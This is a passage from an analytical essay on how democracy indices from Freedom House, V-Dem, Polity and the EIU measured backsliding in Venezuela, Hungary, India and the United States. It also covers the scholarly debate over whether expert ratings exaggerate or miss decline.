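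The 2005 election boycott raised a similar problem. A legislature without a single opposition member usually indicates a closed regime, but here the opposition had chosen not to run. It had real complaints about the electoral roll and about a fingerprint scanner that it believed could reveal how people voted. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2006* (2005) lowered Venezuela's political-rights rating to 4. Whatever the reason for the opposition's absence, the assembly approved what the president wanted for the next five years.

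### How long each verdict took

The lags below start from the December 1998 election and from the approval of the constitution in December 1999. They include the time until Freedom House removed Venezuela from its list of electoral democracies in the edition covering 2008, eight years before it changed the country's rating to Not Free.

| Verdict | Published | Lag from December 1998 | Lag from December 1999 |
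|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom House: Partly Free | By 2000 | 1–2 years | Up to 1 year |
| Polity: below the threshold for democracy | 2007 | 8–9 years | 7–8 years |
| Freedom House: no longer an electoral democracy | January 2009 | 10 years 1 month | 9 years 1 month |
| Polity: fall from 5 to −3 | 2010 | 11–12 years | 10–11 years |
| V-Dem: any verdict | After March 2012 | More than 13 years | More than 12 years |
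| Freedom House: Not Free | Early 2017 | 18 years 2 months | 17 years 2 months |
| EIU: authoritarian regime | Early 2018 | 19 years 2 months | 18 years 2 months |

The 2007 date for Polity assumes that that year's edition already had the score of 5. EIU lowered Venezuela's score by 0.81 in one year, to 3.87, just below the threshold for a hybrid regime, according to Caracas Chronicles' *Democracy Retrenches Globally, Collapses Locally* (2018).

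Freedom House took 18 years and 2 months to rate Venezuela Not Free. The first lower rating came after 1 year and 1 month, the decline from there to Not Free took another 17 years, and publication took the remaining month. The stage between the first lower rating and the threshold was also the longest for most verdicts on Hungary, but there it lasted four to nine years.

"Not Free" is a harsher verdict than "no longer a democracy", so it would be unfair to treat all 17 years as a failure to notice. Venezuela's removal from the list of electoral democracies is the better comparison with V-Dem's verdict on Hungary, and each came about ten years after the leader's election. Freedom House's specialists also used stronger language than its main survey did. Its *Countries at the Crossroads 2011* (2011) described a shift towards electoral authoritarianism after the 2009 amendment. In 2011, the State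 Department was still calling Venezuela "a multiparty constitutional democracy".

The length of the delay also depends on when Venezuela stopped being a democracy. Corrales considers it a "semi-autocracy" by 2006, when Chávez controlled the courts, the electoral council and the whole legislature. On that view, Freedom House removed it from the list of electoral democracies about two years late and rated it Not Free about ten years late. Guerrero and Suárez Iskihata (2017), in *Entendiendo la erosión democrática en América Latina*, study the backsliding of 2009 to 2017. Counted from the 2009 referendum, the Not Free rating came eight years late. But Corrales also notes that the blocked recall of 2016 was the first time irregularities had cancelled a Venezuelan vote rather than biasing the result. If democracy ended only then, the Not Free rating came within a few months.

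## Whether expert ratings exaggerate decline or miss it

The verdicts on Hungary and Venezuela came late, but some political scientists argue that expert ratings exaggerate decline. Andrew Little and Anne Meng, who made this argument about the world as a whole, found that governments lose elections about as often as they did in 2000, although V-Dem's and Freedom House's average scores have fallen. Researchers have since looked for growing pessimism among experts and found no strong sign of it. Slight pessimism remains possible and could account for a good part of the small fall in the world average, but it could not explain a fall as large as Hungary's.

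### The case that experts exaggerate

*PS: Political Science & Politics* published Little and Meng's article in April 2024 with a set of replies. Little and Meng answered their critics in the same issue with *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*.

They call an indicator objective if several qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. A presidential winner's share of the vote meets this test, but whether an election was "free and fair" does not. They define democracy mainly by elections that a government can lose, so most of their indicators concern elections.

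| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
| Governing party loses the election | More common until about 2000, then no clear trend |
| Winner's share of presidential votes or legislative seats | Falling since 1980, so winners dominate less |
| Governing party's years in power, capped at 20 | Roughly constant |
| Several parties may run and voters have a choice | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 (out of 1) in the 1990s, then stable |
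| Suspended elections, broken term limits, opposition boycotts | Rare and stable for 20 years |
| Constitutional limits on leaders | Term limits flat; rules on succession and dismissal slightly more common |
| Attempts to evade term limits, 2000–2018 | 60 attempts in 234 cases, 34 of them successful; no clear trend |
| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
| Journalists killed | Falling since about 2008 |

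Little and Meng also averaged twelve indicators into a rough index. It rose steeply after the Cold War and has been mostly flat since, with a very small fall at the end. They acknowledge that some countries have declined, such as Hungary and Venezuela.

They suggest that part of the gap between their index and the experts' scores comes from a change in the experts. In their model,

*change in score = change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias*

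V-Dem's statistical model corrects for some experts being stricter than others, but it treats each expert's strictness as fixed over time. If all the experts become stricter together, a country's score falls even if its democracy hasn't changed. Little and Meng think that heavy news coverage of backsliding may have had this effect. Mentions of backsliding in the *New York Times* and in academic work have grown much faster than backsliding itself, even as measured by the experts' scores.

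Treisman's *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* explains why experts might overreact. People think an event is more likely if they can easily picture it, and bad news affects them more strongly than good news. They also expect a situation to end the way a similar one did. For example, when a politician at home berates journalists, an observer who has read about Orbán notices the parallel and forgets how many politicians berate journalists without destroying a democracy. Treisman offers these explanations as hypotheses and presents no evidence that they affect the ratings.

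Little and Meng's other explanation is that leaders now weaken democracy more subtly, in ways that experts can see but the paper's indicators don't capture. They accept that this is plausible, but they ask of such leaders, "why are they not staying in power longer?", since leaders who successfully tilt political competition in their favor should win more often.

### Whether experts have become more pessimistic

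Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues replied for V-Dem in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They concede that their model probably could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at the same time, so they looked for signs of such a shift.

Between 2012 and 2022, the Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11, and showed no clear change in more than 100, whereas general pessimism among experts should lower scores nearly everywhere. In the declining countries, ratings for censorship and the repression of civil society fell more often than ratings for vote buying or the running of elections. Yearly changes have also become less similar across countries, which is the opposite of what shared pessimism should produce. Experts have rarely revised their own earlier ratings downward.

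These results are good evidence against a general pessimism among experts that affects every country and question equally, but weaker evidence against the selective pessimism that Treisman describes. If experts judge harshly only where a populist has come to power, scores will fall in some countries and not others, and most on questions about the press and civil society, where such leaders attract the most attention.

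In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues (2024) tested whether the most alarmed experts are the ones who answer surveys. Most of these researchers belong to Bright Line Watch, which has regularly polled American political scientists since 2017. They found that frequent participants rated American democracy no lower than occasional ones. Social media use also made little difference. In October 2022, the average rating out of 100 was 65 among political scientists who did not use Twitter, 68 among those who used it but did not regularly tweet about American democracy, and 66 among those who tweeted about American democracy at least weekly.

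In mid-2023, Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues asked 544 political scientists about V-Dem, 44 of whom had served as its experts. Those V-Dem had invited rated 12 of 13 countries higher, on average, than those it had not invited, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. V-Dem therefore does not seem to recruit unusually pessimistic people. But few of these respondents were rating the country they cover for V-Dem, and comparing political scientists with one another cannot show whether the whole profession has shifted, as the researchers point out. They also compared experts with the American public, which consistently rated American democracy about 10 points lower. This is evidence against the idea that experts are uniquely alarmed, although the public is hardly a neutral standard.

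The most direct test is an experiment on V-Dem's own experts. For *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) added a short survey to V-Dem's 2024 round. About a fifth of active experts, 334 in all, completed it, and 88 per cent of them thought the world had become less democratic over the past decade. Experts who saw a global decline also tended to see one in their own country. Their pessimism about the world may affect how they see their own country, or they may judge the world by the country they know best.

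To separate the two, the researchers asked roughly half the experts about the world first and the rest about their own country first. They also asked about restaurants, a topic unrelated to democracy. In the results below, 0 means things had become substantially worse and 1 means substantially better.

| Trend in the expert's country | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
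|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

When experts thought about global democracy first, they became significantly more pessimistic about restaurants but not about democracy. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that experts can keep general impressions out of judgements in their own field. They may be right, but the interval for democracy is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Question order is also a weak stimulus, because an expert who has read about backsliding for ten years is influenced by that reading whichever question comes first. The experiment makes a large, immediate effect unlikely, but it was not designed to detect a slow change in standards.

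The researchers then compared the survey answers with the ratings the same experts had given V-Dem for 2012 and 2023. Among experts on the same country, those who were more pessimistic about the world had recorded somewhat larger declines. On questions scored from 0 to 1, a simulation based on this pattern predicted an average change of −0.03 for a panel as pessimistic as the real one and +0.04 for an equally optimistic panel.

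### What the objective indicators leave out

Knutsen and colleagues also criticized the indicators by calculating Little and Meng's index for single countries. China scores a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Its EDI that year was 0.10. Its score on Little and Meng's index falls to 0.75 in 2018, when Xi Jinping removed term limits. Turkey scores highest in 1980, the year the army seized power.

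Little and Meng reply that they built the index only to summarise worldwide trends and had warned readers not to use it for single countries. This is a fair defence against the comparison of levels, but not against two other findings, which also affect the trend.

Several indicators make a perfect score very easy to get. On the seven-point scale for legislative elections, the five lowest levels are for countries where no opposition party has a seat, and a country gets the top score as long as the largest party has less than 75 per cent of the seats. A government can do a lot of damage before such a score changes. Hungary's governing parties, for instance, won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, 2014 and 2018, which is still below the 75 per cent threshold.

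Much of the data is also missing. In 43 per cent of country-years, at least a quarter of the twelve indicators have no value. Knutsen and colleagues found that gaps are more common where the EDI is falling, so averages of the available data tend to leave out declining countries. Little and Meng reply that many of the gaps come from dictatorships without elections, and that this is a reason to analyse democracies and autocracies separately.

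Freedom House defended its ratings by showing which had fallen. In *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, Gorokhovskaia reports that its average scores for elections have hardly changed since 2005, and even improved slightly until 2015, while those for freedom of expression, freedom of association and the rule of law fell significantly. Freedom House's analysts therefore largely agree with Little and Meng about elections, which would be odd if general pessimism were distorting the analysts' judgement.

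Gorokhovskaia also shows that counts of journalists killed or imprisoned can mislead. Thirty-one journalists died for their work in Russia before 2010 and six afterwards, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, yet independent Russian media now exist only abroad. In Nicaragua, two journalists have been murdered since 1993 and two were in prison when she wrote. Those figures don't include the 20 independent news outlets that closed in 2021 under government pressure or the newspapers whose ink and paper the authorities seized.

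Both sides accept that no measure of democracy is free of judgement, but disagree about how much this matters. Knutsen and colleagues point out that even in one of the election datasets Little and Meng use, two coders of the same case agreed only 83 per cent of the time on average. Little and Meng find this argument puzzling, because V-Dem's own codebook separates "factual" variables from those that experts rate.

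The philosopher Crasnow (2025), in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science*, distinguishes three uses of "objective". A person making a judgement is objective if she is detached, a method if it is reliable, and a result if it is accurate. Little and Meng's worry starts with whether the experts are detached. V-Dem responds with its method, including its checks on how far experts agree. Neither detachment nor a reliable method guarantees an accurate result. Anyone would arrive at China's perfect score, for example, but it is wrong as a measure of democracy.

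Crasnow proposes "coherence objectivity" for contested concepts such as democracy, which means judging a measure by how well its use fits with scientific practice. Her model is the history of the thermometer. Scientists used the unreliable sensation of heat to build the first instruments, then used the instruments to correct the sensation. This is a sensible account of how measures of democracy improve, but it offers little protection against the problem Little and Meng raise. If researchers across a whole discipline become more pessimistic, their measures and their other research could shift together and still fit each other.

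### Predicting the scores from observable facts

In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues tested for changing standards without creating a new index. They collected 26 observable facts about each country, such as vote shares, seat shares, changes of government and the number of consecutive elections held. They then trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict existing democracy scores from these facts. They used only training data from before 2000, when hardly anyone was writing about backsliding.

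The model thus learned how experts turned facts into scores in calmer times. Weitzel and colleagues used it to predict the scores for 2000 to 2022 from the facts alone. The table shows averages for 167 countries, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Index | Published: peak | Published: last year | Fall | Predicted: peak | Predicted: 2022 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem's EDI | 0.531 (2012) | 0.494 (2022) | 0.037 | 0.553 (2017) | 0.542 | 0.011 |
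| Freedom House | 0.586 (2005) | 0.526 (2022) | 0.060 | 0.652 (2017) | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| Polity | 0.710 (2015) | 0.705 (2018) | 0.005 | 0.710 (2016) | 0.688 | 0.022 |

The observable facts therefore point to a global decline, but it starts around 2018 and is very small. For V-Dem, the predicted decline begins five years later than the published one and is less than a third as large, although nearly all the published scores lie within the predictions' margin of error. The gap is much wider for Freedom House, whose published average began to fall in 2006, while the predictions kept rising until 2017.

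Weitzel and colleagues suspect that Freedom House changed its methods. Around its 2006 edition, it reworded questions and guidelines and increased the number of analysts from 14 to 23. The 2023 report had 128. The researchers conclude that Freedom House's scores are probably not reliable for measuring change over time. Two of the four researchers, John Gerring and Daniel Pemstein, also signed V-Dem's reply, so their finding is more credible because it partly supports the other side.

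Bias may not explain all of the remaining gap. The model's scores for Hungary, India, Thailand and Turkey since 2000 are clearly more favourable than V-Dem's. Little and Meng count Hungary as a case of backsliding, so for Hungary, at least, it is more likely that the 26 facts leave out something the experts saw.

The researchers also tested their method on earlier global declines, and it detected those between the world wars and in the 1970s. But a cancelled election registers in the model immediately, and earlier breakdowns more often involved one. Little and Meng cite an estimate that elected or sitting leaders were responsible for about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s, when coups caused many of the others, and for about 90 per cent of more recent ones. Detecting the earlier declines is therefore limited evidence that the model can track the kind of breakdown that is now most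 common.

### The world average and the single country

In *The Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave*, Levitsky and Way side with Little and Meng but mainly blame how index producers present their data. V-Dem's count of democracies fell from 96 in 2017 to 90 in 2022, which was still about twice the 1986 count of 44, yet V-Dem announced that the global level of democracy had fallen back to that of 1986. That claim is based on weighting countries by population, so it depends heavily on India. V-Dem's newest count is 87 democracies for 2025, so the decline has continued, but its scale has not changed.

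Levitsky and Way also think V-Dem is too harsh on some countries. It put Malaysia, which has had three democratic changes of government since 2018, in the same category as Russia. It also recorded a decline in Ukraine after protesters toppled an autocratic president in 2014. Because experts do not explain their ratings, outsiders cannot tell why.

Errors of this kind hardly affect the world average. Little and Meng calculate that if experts wrongly marked ten countries down by a fifth of the scale, the average for about 200 countries would fall by only 0.01. Correct ratings of a few countries also have little effect. Hungary's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.36 in ten years, which lowered the average of V-Dem's 179 countries by 0.002. A flat world average is therefore no evidence that the experts misjudged Hungary, and accurate ratings of ten backsliding countries would not prove that the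 world is becoming less democratic.

Whether expert bias could explain a decline depends on how large the decline is. In Marquardt and colleagues' simulation, the gap between a pessimistic panel and an equally optimistic one was 0.07. A bias of that size would be far too small to produce Hungary's fall of 0.36, but it is larger than the average change in the ratings they studied, which was only −0.03 between 2012 and 2023. The true bias may well be smaller than 0.07, because that figure is a correlation and part of it probably comes from experts who judge the world by their own country. Marquardt and colleagues call the role of pessimism minor at most, but even a minor bias could account for a large share of the small global decline.

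Averages across all countries can also hide opposite trends in democracies and autocracies. According to Little and Meng, the political scientist Michael Miller argues that researchers should study backsliding only in democracies, because that is where the evidence shows the recent decline. They reply that he compares the two trends without testing whether the difference is statistically reliable. In their own data, the rate at which governments lose elections has been roughly flat for 15 years in both democracies and autocracies.

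### Capture carried out through law

Other researchers think the indices are too lenient. *Autocratic Legalism and the Measures of Democracy*, a draft paper by Rohlfing and Wind (2022), argues that Polity, Freedom House and V-Dem all struggle to register what the lawyer Kim Lane Scheppele calls "autocratic legalism", in which a government with a genuine majority uses valid legal procedures to take over the institutions that are supposed to check it. Nobody breaks the law in an obvious way, so raters have no single event to mark down.

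In Poland, the Law and Justice party governed from 2015 without the majority it needed to change the constitution. It filled the Constitutional Tribunal with loyal judges and used an ordinary law to lower the retirement age for other judges. When parliament would not tighten the abortion law, the government's side turned to the tribunal, which banned nearly all abortions in October 2020. In Hungary, the government's allies could replace the editors of critical news outlets, so they did not need to ban the outlets.

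Rohlfing and Wind see a practical danger in this because the European Commission consults Freedom House for its rule-of-law reports. If the ratings understate the damage or the indices disagree, governments reluctant to act against a fellow member state have an excuse to wait.

The Hungarian record supports only part of their argument. They write that media capture hardly affected the ratings, but the media rating in *Nations in Transit* was among the first to fall. Their claim about the courts is better supported, since the judiciary rating did not change in response to the Fourth Amendment.

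Freedom House's safeguards against exaggeration help explain such misses. According to Gorokhovskaia, analysts need evidence of a triggering event's effect, as well as the event itself, before they change a score. A law that enlarges a court may not produce such evidence until years later, when the new judges decide a case that matters to the government. This requirement keeps analysts from reacting to headlines, but it also prevents them from acting on what a lawyer can already read in the text of the law.

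Expert ratings can both miss decline and exaggerate it. Experts may be too lenient while a government is quietly changing the rules, then too harsh once its leader has become notorious. The scores would then show a later and steeper decline than the one that happened, and the delay in lowering them would be a failure even if the final score were too low.

### How slowly election results reveal a decline

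An incumbent's defeat is hard to misjudge, but it provides evidence only after an election. Weitzel and colleagues acknowledge that if a ruling party shuts down the main opposition newspaper and gains votes as a result, their model won't reflect the change until the next election year. They expect the delay to be short because most countries vote regularly.

Little and Meng's measure of whether incumbents lose uses each country's most recent election, so it can lag behind events by years. In Hungary, the governing party lost to Fidesz in April 2010, which gave the country the best possible value until April 2014. By then Fidesz had rewritten the constitution and the electoral law. The value worsened when Fidesz was re-elected, but governments in healthy democracies win re-election too. The value returned to its best level when Orbán lost in 2026.

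In Venezuela, the same measure would have improved when the opposition won the legislative election of December 2015, but the Supreme Court then stripped the new assembly of its power.

In a single country, it takes many elections to tell a captured system from a popular government. Suppose governments lose half of fair elections and each result is independent of the last. The chance of five wins in a row is then about 3 per cent. With elections every four years, an observer who wants to be that sure would have to wait 20 years. If governments lose only a third of the time, roughly the worldwide rate in the 2000s, the observer would need to see nine wins in a row, which takes 36 years.

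Pooling many countries shortens the wait for enough data but makes it harder to see a decline in a few of them. Suppose that 180 countries hold 40 elections a year and that governments normally lose a third of them. Then elections in 20 of these countries become so unfair that governments there lose only a tenth of the time. The worldwide rate drops from 33.3 to about 30.7 per cent. Over five years, or 200 elections, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 3.3 percentage points, so nobody could detect the change. This partly answers Little and Meng's question about why leaders are not staying in power longer, since some may be, but too few to detect in the worldwide rate.

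Objective indicators do not have to be this slow. Public records show when a parliament enlarges a court or a regulator refuses a licence, and Little and Meng want researchers to collect such events for every country. A complete list would record legal changes within days and would be hard to bias. But it would also include many ordinary reforms, and someone would still have to judge which were meant to keep a government in power.

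## Disputed verdicts on the United States, India and Orbán's Hungary

V-Dem classified Hungary and India as electoral autocracies for 2025, and the United States as an electoral democracy that had just stopped being a liberal democracy. Informed people reject each of these verdicts, some as too harsh and others as too mild. Such disputes usually combine several disagreements, which may be about the facts, what democracy is, where the threshold lies, or timing. It helps to separate them before deciding who is right.

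### How to sort a disagreement

| They differ on | How to recognise it | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | They answer narrow, dated questions differently, such as whether the government obeyed a court order | Documents, court records, election data |
| Concept | They accept the same facts but count or weigh different things | Stating each definition and applying it to other countries |
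| Threshold | They would give similar scores but draw the line in different places | Comparing scores and margins of error instead of labels |
| Timing | They use the same line but describe different years, or one side is forecasting | Checking the year described, then waiting for later evidence |

The best way to start is to write out each claim with its definition and year. "Hungary is an autocracy" can mean that the opposition cannot win or that it competes at a heavy disadvantage. An opposition victory refutes only the first claim.

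Anyone who makes an argument about one country should also be willing to accept the same argument about a country whose government they like better or worse.

### How often the line itself is uncertain

V-Dem placed 21 of the 179 countries it classified for 2025, almost 12 per cent, in the grey zone between democracy and autocracy. Classification was also uncertain in 2020, when Lührmann and colleagues reported that autocracies outnumbered democracies, by 92 to 87, for the first time since 2001. They noted that 22 countries were too close to the line to classify with confidence, so there might have been as few as 75 autocracies.

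| Country | Category for 2025 | EDI | LDI | Other category V-Dem considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.74 | 0.57 | Liberal democracy |
| Nigeria | Electoral democracy | 0.50 | 0.31 | Electoral autocracy |
| Mexico | Electoral autocracy | 0.47 | 0.22 | Electoral democracy |
| Hungary | Electoral autocracy | 0.42 | 0.32 | None |
| India | Electoral autocracy | 0.38 | 0.26 | None |

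Nigeria and Mexico are on opposite sides of the line for counting as a democracy, although their Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) scores differ by less than the margin of error. Mexico is closer to counting as a democracy than Hungary is, despite its lower Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) score, because the line depends on elections and the freedoms around them, not on the courts.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the cut-offs between categories "arbitrary" in a commentary printed with the report by Nord and colleagues. They add that countries in the same category may be quite different.

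Hungary was just outside the grey zone. Among the countries V-Dem marks as possible democracies, Somaliland has the lowest EDI, at 0.44. A slightly lower threshold could therefore have changed the verdict on Hungary, but it would have to be much lower to change India's.

### Hungary: whether an autocrat can lose an election

On 12 April 2026, after sixteen years in power, Viktor Orbán lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Turnout was nearly 78 per cent, the highest since the fall of communism, and Tisza won two-thirds of the seats. Within hours, Orbán called the defeat "painful, but clear", congratulated Magyar and said that his party, Fidesz, would go into opposition.

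The European Conservative's *Orbán Defeat Dismantles Brussels' False Narrative About Hungary* (2026) argues that Orbán's defeat disproves the charge of autocracy. Critics had said that he had tilted the system so far that nobody could beat him, and that he would use the courts or the state to stay in power if he lost. The opposition campaigned openly and power changed hands peacefully. The article argues that a closed system would not have given the opposition a two-thirds majority. It accepts that some criticism of Hungary was legitimate but considers the charge of autocracy ideological, because European leaders began to speak of Hungary's return as soon as it elected a government they preferred.

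Végh, in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, answers that such regimes can lose because they rely on real elections for their legitimacy. In her view, Hungary had not held a fair election since 2010. Fidesz dominated the media and kept changing the electoral rules to its own advantage, while manipulation on election day remained limited and well hidden. It lost in 2026 because several things happened together:

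- The economy had stagnated, and the government's corruption had become more visible.
- Magyar won over rural and formerly pro-government voters, and smaller parties stood aside to avoid splitting the vote.
- Volunteers watched polling places in areas with a history of vote-buying and intimidation.
- Independent news outlets, many of them funded by readers, published insiders' allegations of abuse of power.

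Végh thinks that with large-scale fraud or harsher repression, Orbán would have lost the appearance of democracy on which his rule depended and might have scared off foreign investors.

Kelemen (2026), in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, adds that Orbán's own electoral system worked against him. It gave a large bonus in seats to the biggest party because Orbán had expected a divided opposition. Kelemen also disputes a German newspaper's conclusion that Hungary's democracy worked without needing lectures from Brussels. The European Union began suspending funds to Hungary at the end of 2022, which in his view slowed the economy and weakened Orbán's patronage network. What caused the defeat is a factual question, and economists could test at least part of it.

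The larger dispute depends on definitions. Lührmann and colleagues define an electoral authoritarian regime as one that holds multiparty elections but tilts the playing field so far towards the incumbent that it is no longer a democracy. The definition of competitive authoritarianism explicitly allows for an opposition victory. A defeat is therefore compatible with both labels as they were defined before the election. By V-Dem's current classification, governments of electoral autocracies had already lost elections in Montenegro in 2020, Zambia in 2021, Fiji in 2022 and Mauritius in 2024.

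The European Conservative article refutes the claim that Orbán could not lose or would not leave office, but not the claim that the election was unfair. Some critics had come close to making the first claim, and Kelemen recalls that Orbán's hold on power had seemed unbreakable.

The reply also has a weakness, because if both a victory and a defeat fit the label, a single election result is weak evidence for or against it. Suppose again that governments lose a third of fair elections and a tenth of unfair ones. Fidesz won as the governing party in 2014, 2018 and 2022, then lost in 2026. The chance of that sequence is about 10 per cent if all four elections were fair and about 7 per cent if all were unfair. The results alone therefore barely favour either side, and the case for autocracy has to depend on evidence about the conditions of competition.

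Some of that evidence now looks weaker, because the system that turned 45 per cent of the vote into two-thirds of the seats for Fidesz in 2014 also produced a two-thirds majority for Tisza. A bonus for the party that comes first is disproportionate but not partisan in itself, even if Orbán introduced it for partisan reasons. The evidence about control of the media and the use of state money in campaigns is as strong as it was before the election. Orbán's concession counts in his favour, but a defeat on that scale left him little to contest, and it is unknown how he would have reacted to a narrow one.

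Some specialists agree that Orbán damaged democracy but don't think he completed the change to authoritarian rule. In *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, Corrales and Stokes (2026) count 27 cases of democratic erosion in 22 countries since 1999. They put Orbán among the twenty leaders who left office without completing a transition to authoritarianism, and consider only Nicaragua and Venezuela consolidated authoritarian systems. Voters removed six of the leaders, in Hungary, Poland, Brazil, the United States, Botswana and Zambia. Of these six countries, V-Dem had classified only Hungary and Zambia as autocracies by the time voters removed their leaders. Corrales and Stokes therefore differ from V-Dem mainly in reserving "authoritarian" for a more complete takeover.

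V-Dem's verdict on Orbán's Hungary is defensible by its own definition, but the word "autocracy" probably misled some readers into thinking that voters could no longer change their government. "Competitive authoritarianism" is a better description because it means that elections were unfair but the government could still lose them.

V-Dem's ratings for 2026 are due in March 2027. Some experts may then also raise their ratings for earlier years because they know Orbán lost. The EDI of 0.42 for 2025 is therefore worth keeping as V-Dem's last estimate from before the election. Tisza's majority is large enough to change the constitution, and Kelemen thinks the party may need almost unconstrained power to dismantle what Orbán built. This gives the raters a new problem, because a government that replaces its predecessor's judges may take much the same legal steps whether it is repairing a court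 or capturing it.

### India: one country, several verdicts

In March 2020, Lührmann and colleagues still classified India as an electoral democracy but described it as "on the verge of losing its status". India's LDI had fallen from 0.55 in 2009 to 0.36 in 2019. They attributed the decline to shrinking space for the media, civil society and the opposition under Prime Minister Narendra Modi. In its 2021 report, V-Dem classified India as an electoral autocracy and dated the change to 2019, the year of Modi's re-election.

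The 2026 report moves the date to 2017. Its text says India has been an "electoral democracy" since that year, evidently a mistake for "electoral autocracy". The report's table lists India as an electoral autocracy, its population figures include India in that category, and the sentence appears in a passage about countries that are now autocracies.

| Published | V-Dem's category for India | Year of the change |
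|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Electoral democracy | – |
| March 2021 | Electoral autocracy | 2019 |
| March 2026 | Electoral autocracy | 2017 |

In March 2020, V-Dem was thus warning of a breakdown that it now dates to 2017. Its verdict came in March 2021, 6 years and 10 months after Modi took office in May 2014. By the current data, that was more than three years after the end of 2017, the year India crossed the threshold. Most of that delay appears only because V-Dem has since re-estimated the scores.

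Freedom House downgraded India from Free to Partly Free in the same month as V-Dem's 2021 verdict. India's total score fell from 71 to 67, entirely because its civil liberties score dropped from 37 to 33, below the 35 it needed to stay Free. Freedom House cited pressure on critics of the government, discrimination and violence against Muslims, and a harsh pandemic lockdown that displaced millions of migrant workers. But India's political rights score stayed at 34 out of 40, and the country still met the survey's requirements for an electoral democracy.

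The two organisations therefore agreed that India was becoming less democratic but disagreed on whether it was still a democracy. Much of this disagreement comes from how they define democracy. V-Dem includes freedom of expression and association in its electoral index, so a country can lose its democratic status by restricting journalists and activists. Freedom House counts most of these restrictions under civil liberties, so India could lose many points there and still qualify as an electoral democracy.

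India's information ministry called the Freedom House report "misleading, incorrect and misplaced". It pointed out that parties opposed to Modi governed many states after elections run by an independent commission, which Freedom House's high score for political rights already largely reflects. The ministry also disputed particular charges, and these factual objections need checking one by one. For instance, it noted that the states, not the national government, are responsible for policing, which may weaken the case against Modi but doesn't make people in those states any freer.

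Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, accused the raters of hypocrisy and called them self-appointed custodians of the world. His criticism may explain why Indians resent the ratings, but it has no bearing on whether the ratings are accurate.

Advisers to the prime minister made a more substantial objection in 2022. They complained that the indices rely on the opinions of a few anonymous experts, and that some had put India at about the level of the Emergency of 1975–1977, when Indira Gandhi's government postponed elections, jailed opposition leaders and censored the press. Nord and colleagues report that the population-weighted LDI for South and Central Asia, which India dominates, is back at its level in 1976, during the Emergency.

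It is hard to believe that India is as undemocratic today as it was then, given that Modi's party lost its majority in the 2024 election and had to govern with allies. V-Dem's experts tend to be more reliable on changes within one country than on comparisons between countries, so an implausible comparison between two periods in India is a good reason to doubt the score. But it casts more doubt on the size of the decline than on its direction. Freedom House also found a decline, using a different method, and the government's replies do not show that the press or civil society became freer.

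The evidence that India has become less democratic is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is no longer a democracy. V-Dem's EDI estimate for India, 0.38, is well below the threshold for democracy, but a reader who defines democracy mainly by competitive elections has good reason to reject that classification.

### The United States: a large fall or a small one

V-Dem reported that the American LDI fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, a loss of 24 per cent, and that the country dropped from 20th to 51st place. The largest loss was in Congress's ability to check the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61. Congress had allowed the administration to cancel or redirect spending it had approved, and rarely investigated the executive. The score for judicial constraints fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. The score for freedom of expression was 0.73, down from 0.94 in 2023.

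The principal investigators who criticise the report's "inflated language" do not dispute this result. They call the American decline the year's "big story", although the LDI did not change significantly in 175 of 179 countries.

Freedom House and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) also lowered their scores, but by much less. The LDI fell by 18 per cent of its scale, the Freedom House score by 3 per cent and the EIU score by 2 per cent. Part of the gap comes from differences in what the indices measure, because checks on the executive make up a large part of the LDI but only a few of Freedom House's 25 questions. V-Dem's EDI, which leaves out most of these checks, fell by 10 per cent of its scale, from 0.84 to 0.74. That is still more than three times the Freedom House drop, so the raters probably also disagree about how much conditions worsened, especially for the media.

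The loss of liberal-democracy status is less certain than the fall itself. The United States scored 0.75 on the liberal component, just short of the required 0.8. Because the margin of error is 0.06, V-Dem marks it as a possible liberal democracy. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) describes the country as slipping towards a "democratic grey zone", but the country's score on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) is far above the boundary with autocracy.

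American elections may also be less stable than V-Dem's scores for 2025 suggest, because those scores are still based on the 2024 election. In 2025, the administration requested voter lists from nearly every state and sued those that refused. The president also ordered new proof-of-citizenship rules for voter registration, though courts blocked many of the order's provisions.

Polity had given a harsher verdict. Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy in 2025* notes that Polity lowered the United States from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, just below its threshold for a democracy. In January 2025, Polity's producers wrote that the country was no longer a democracy and was "at the cusp of autocracy". Trump's second term was at most eleven days old at the time, so that verdict can hardly depend on what the new administration did.

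Steven Levitsky, who developed the idea of competitive authoritarianism with Lucan Way, now considers the American regime a form of authoritarianism. In 2025, he, Way and Daniel Ziblatt proposed judging a country by how much people stand to lose by opposing its government. By that test, plenty of evidence supports their view. Trump issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents, sued newspapers over their reporting and used federal funding to pressure universities. The Steady State, a group of more than 300 former national security officials, concluded that the country was moving into competitive authoritarianism.

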